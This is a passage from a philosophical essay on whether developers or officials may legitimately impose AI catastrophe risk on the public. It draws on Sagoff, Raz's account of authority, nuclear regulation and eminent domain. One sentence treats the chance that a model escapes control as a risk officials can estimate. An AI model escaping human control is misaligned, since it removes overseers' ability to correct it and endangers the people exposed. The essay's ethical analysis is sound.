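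Officials may also decide better than the public would. Sagoff illustrates the argument for leaving risk to experts with benzene, which causes cancer. Suppose exposure is equally dangerous at home and at work but costs a thousand times as much to reduce at work. Anyone who wanted the most safety for the money would start with homes. The public tends to insist on the workplace instead, which looks irrational, so experts conclude that they should make the decision.

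Sagoff replies that people want control over the conditions in which they live as well as safety, so they object more to a danger that someone else imposes. An official may therefore know far better than a voter how likely a model is to escape, but no better than the voter whether she would rather avoid that risk.

Even so, the developer's reply is largely right about how governments work. In the early 1980s America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, held workshops where invited people from technical fields, the social sciences and the humanities discussed the ethics and politics of a safety goal for reactors. It adopted a goal in 1986 after public comment, without asking every household how safe a reactor should be. That was a respectable way to decide for millions of people, but the decision was still the regulator's, and the households had not consented to it.

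Joseph Raz set demanding conditions for consent, but he also gave the best-known account of authority without it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by relying on her own judgement. A driver does well to obey a speed limit set by engineers who have studied the bend, even if she doesn't know what they know and never agreed to the limit.

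On this account, officials' knowledge matters because it improves their decisions. It doesn't have to stand in for anyone else's knowledge, since the limit can be legitimate even if the driver is ignorant. Relying on authority therefore makes officials' competence more important than relying on consent would. Engineers who never looked at the bend can't say that drivers should trust their judgement of it, whereas a well-informed patient can validly agree even to a foolish operation.

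People bound by officials' authority also keep complaints that they would have given up by consenting. An American city can take a family's house to build a road, without the family's agreement, if it pays fair compensation. The planners may know far more about traffic than the family does, and the taking may be entirely legitimate, but the family has not sold the house. A developer that appeals to officials' authority is likewise not claiming that the people at risk agreed. The "democratic greenlight" that Lazar and Pascal wanted would bring the citizens of one country closer to consenting, but those who were outvoted would still be bound by authority.

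It is harder to explain how American officials could have this authority over people abroad. Raz was writing about directives, such as speed limits, that help people act on their own reasons. When the US government lets a company train a model, it gives a farmer in Ethiopia no directive to follow, so it can't be helping her act on her own reasons. It allows the company to expose her to a risk that her own government has not authorised and could not prevent.
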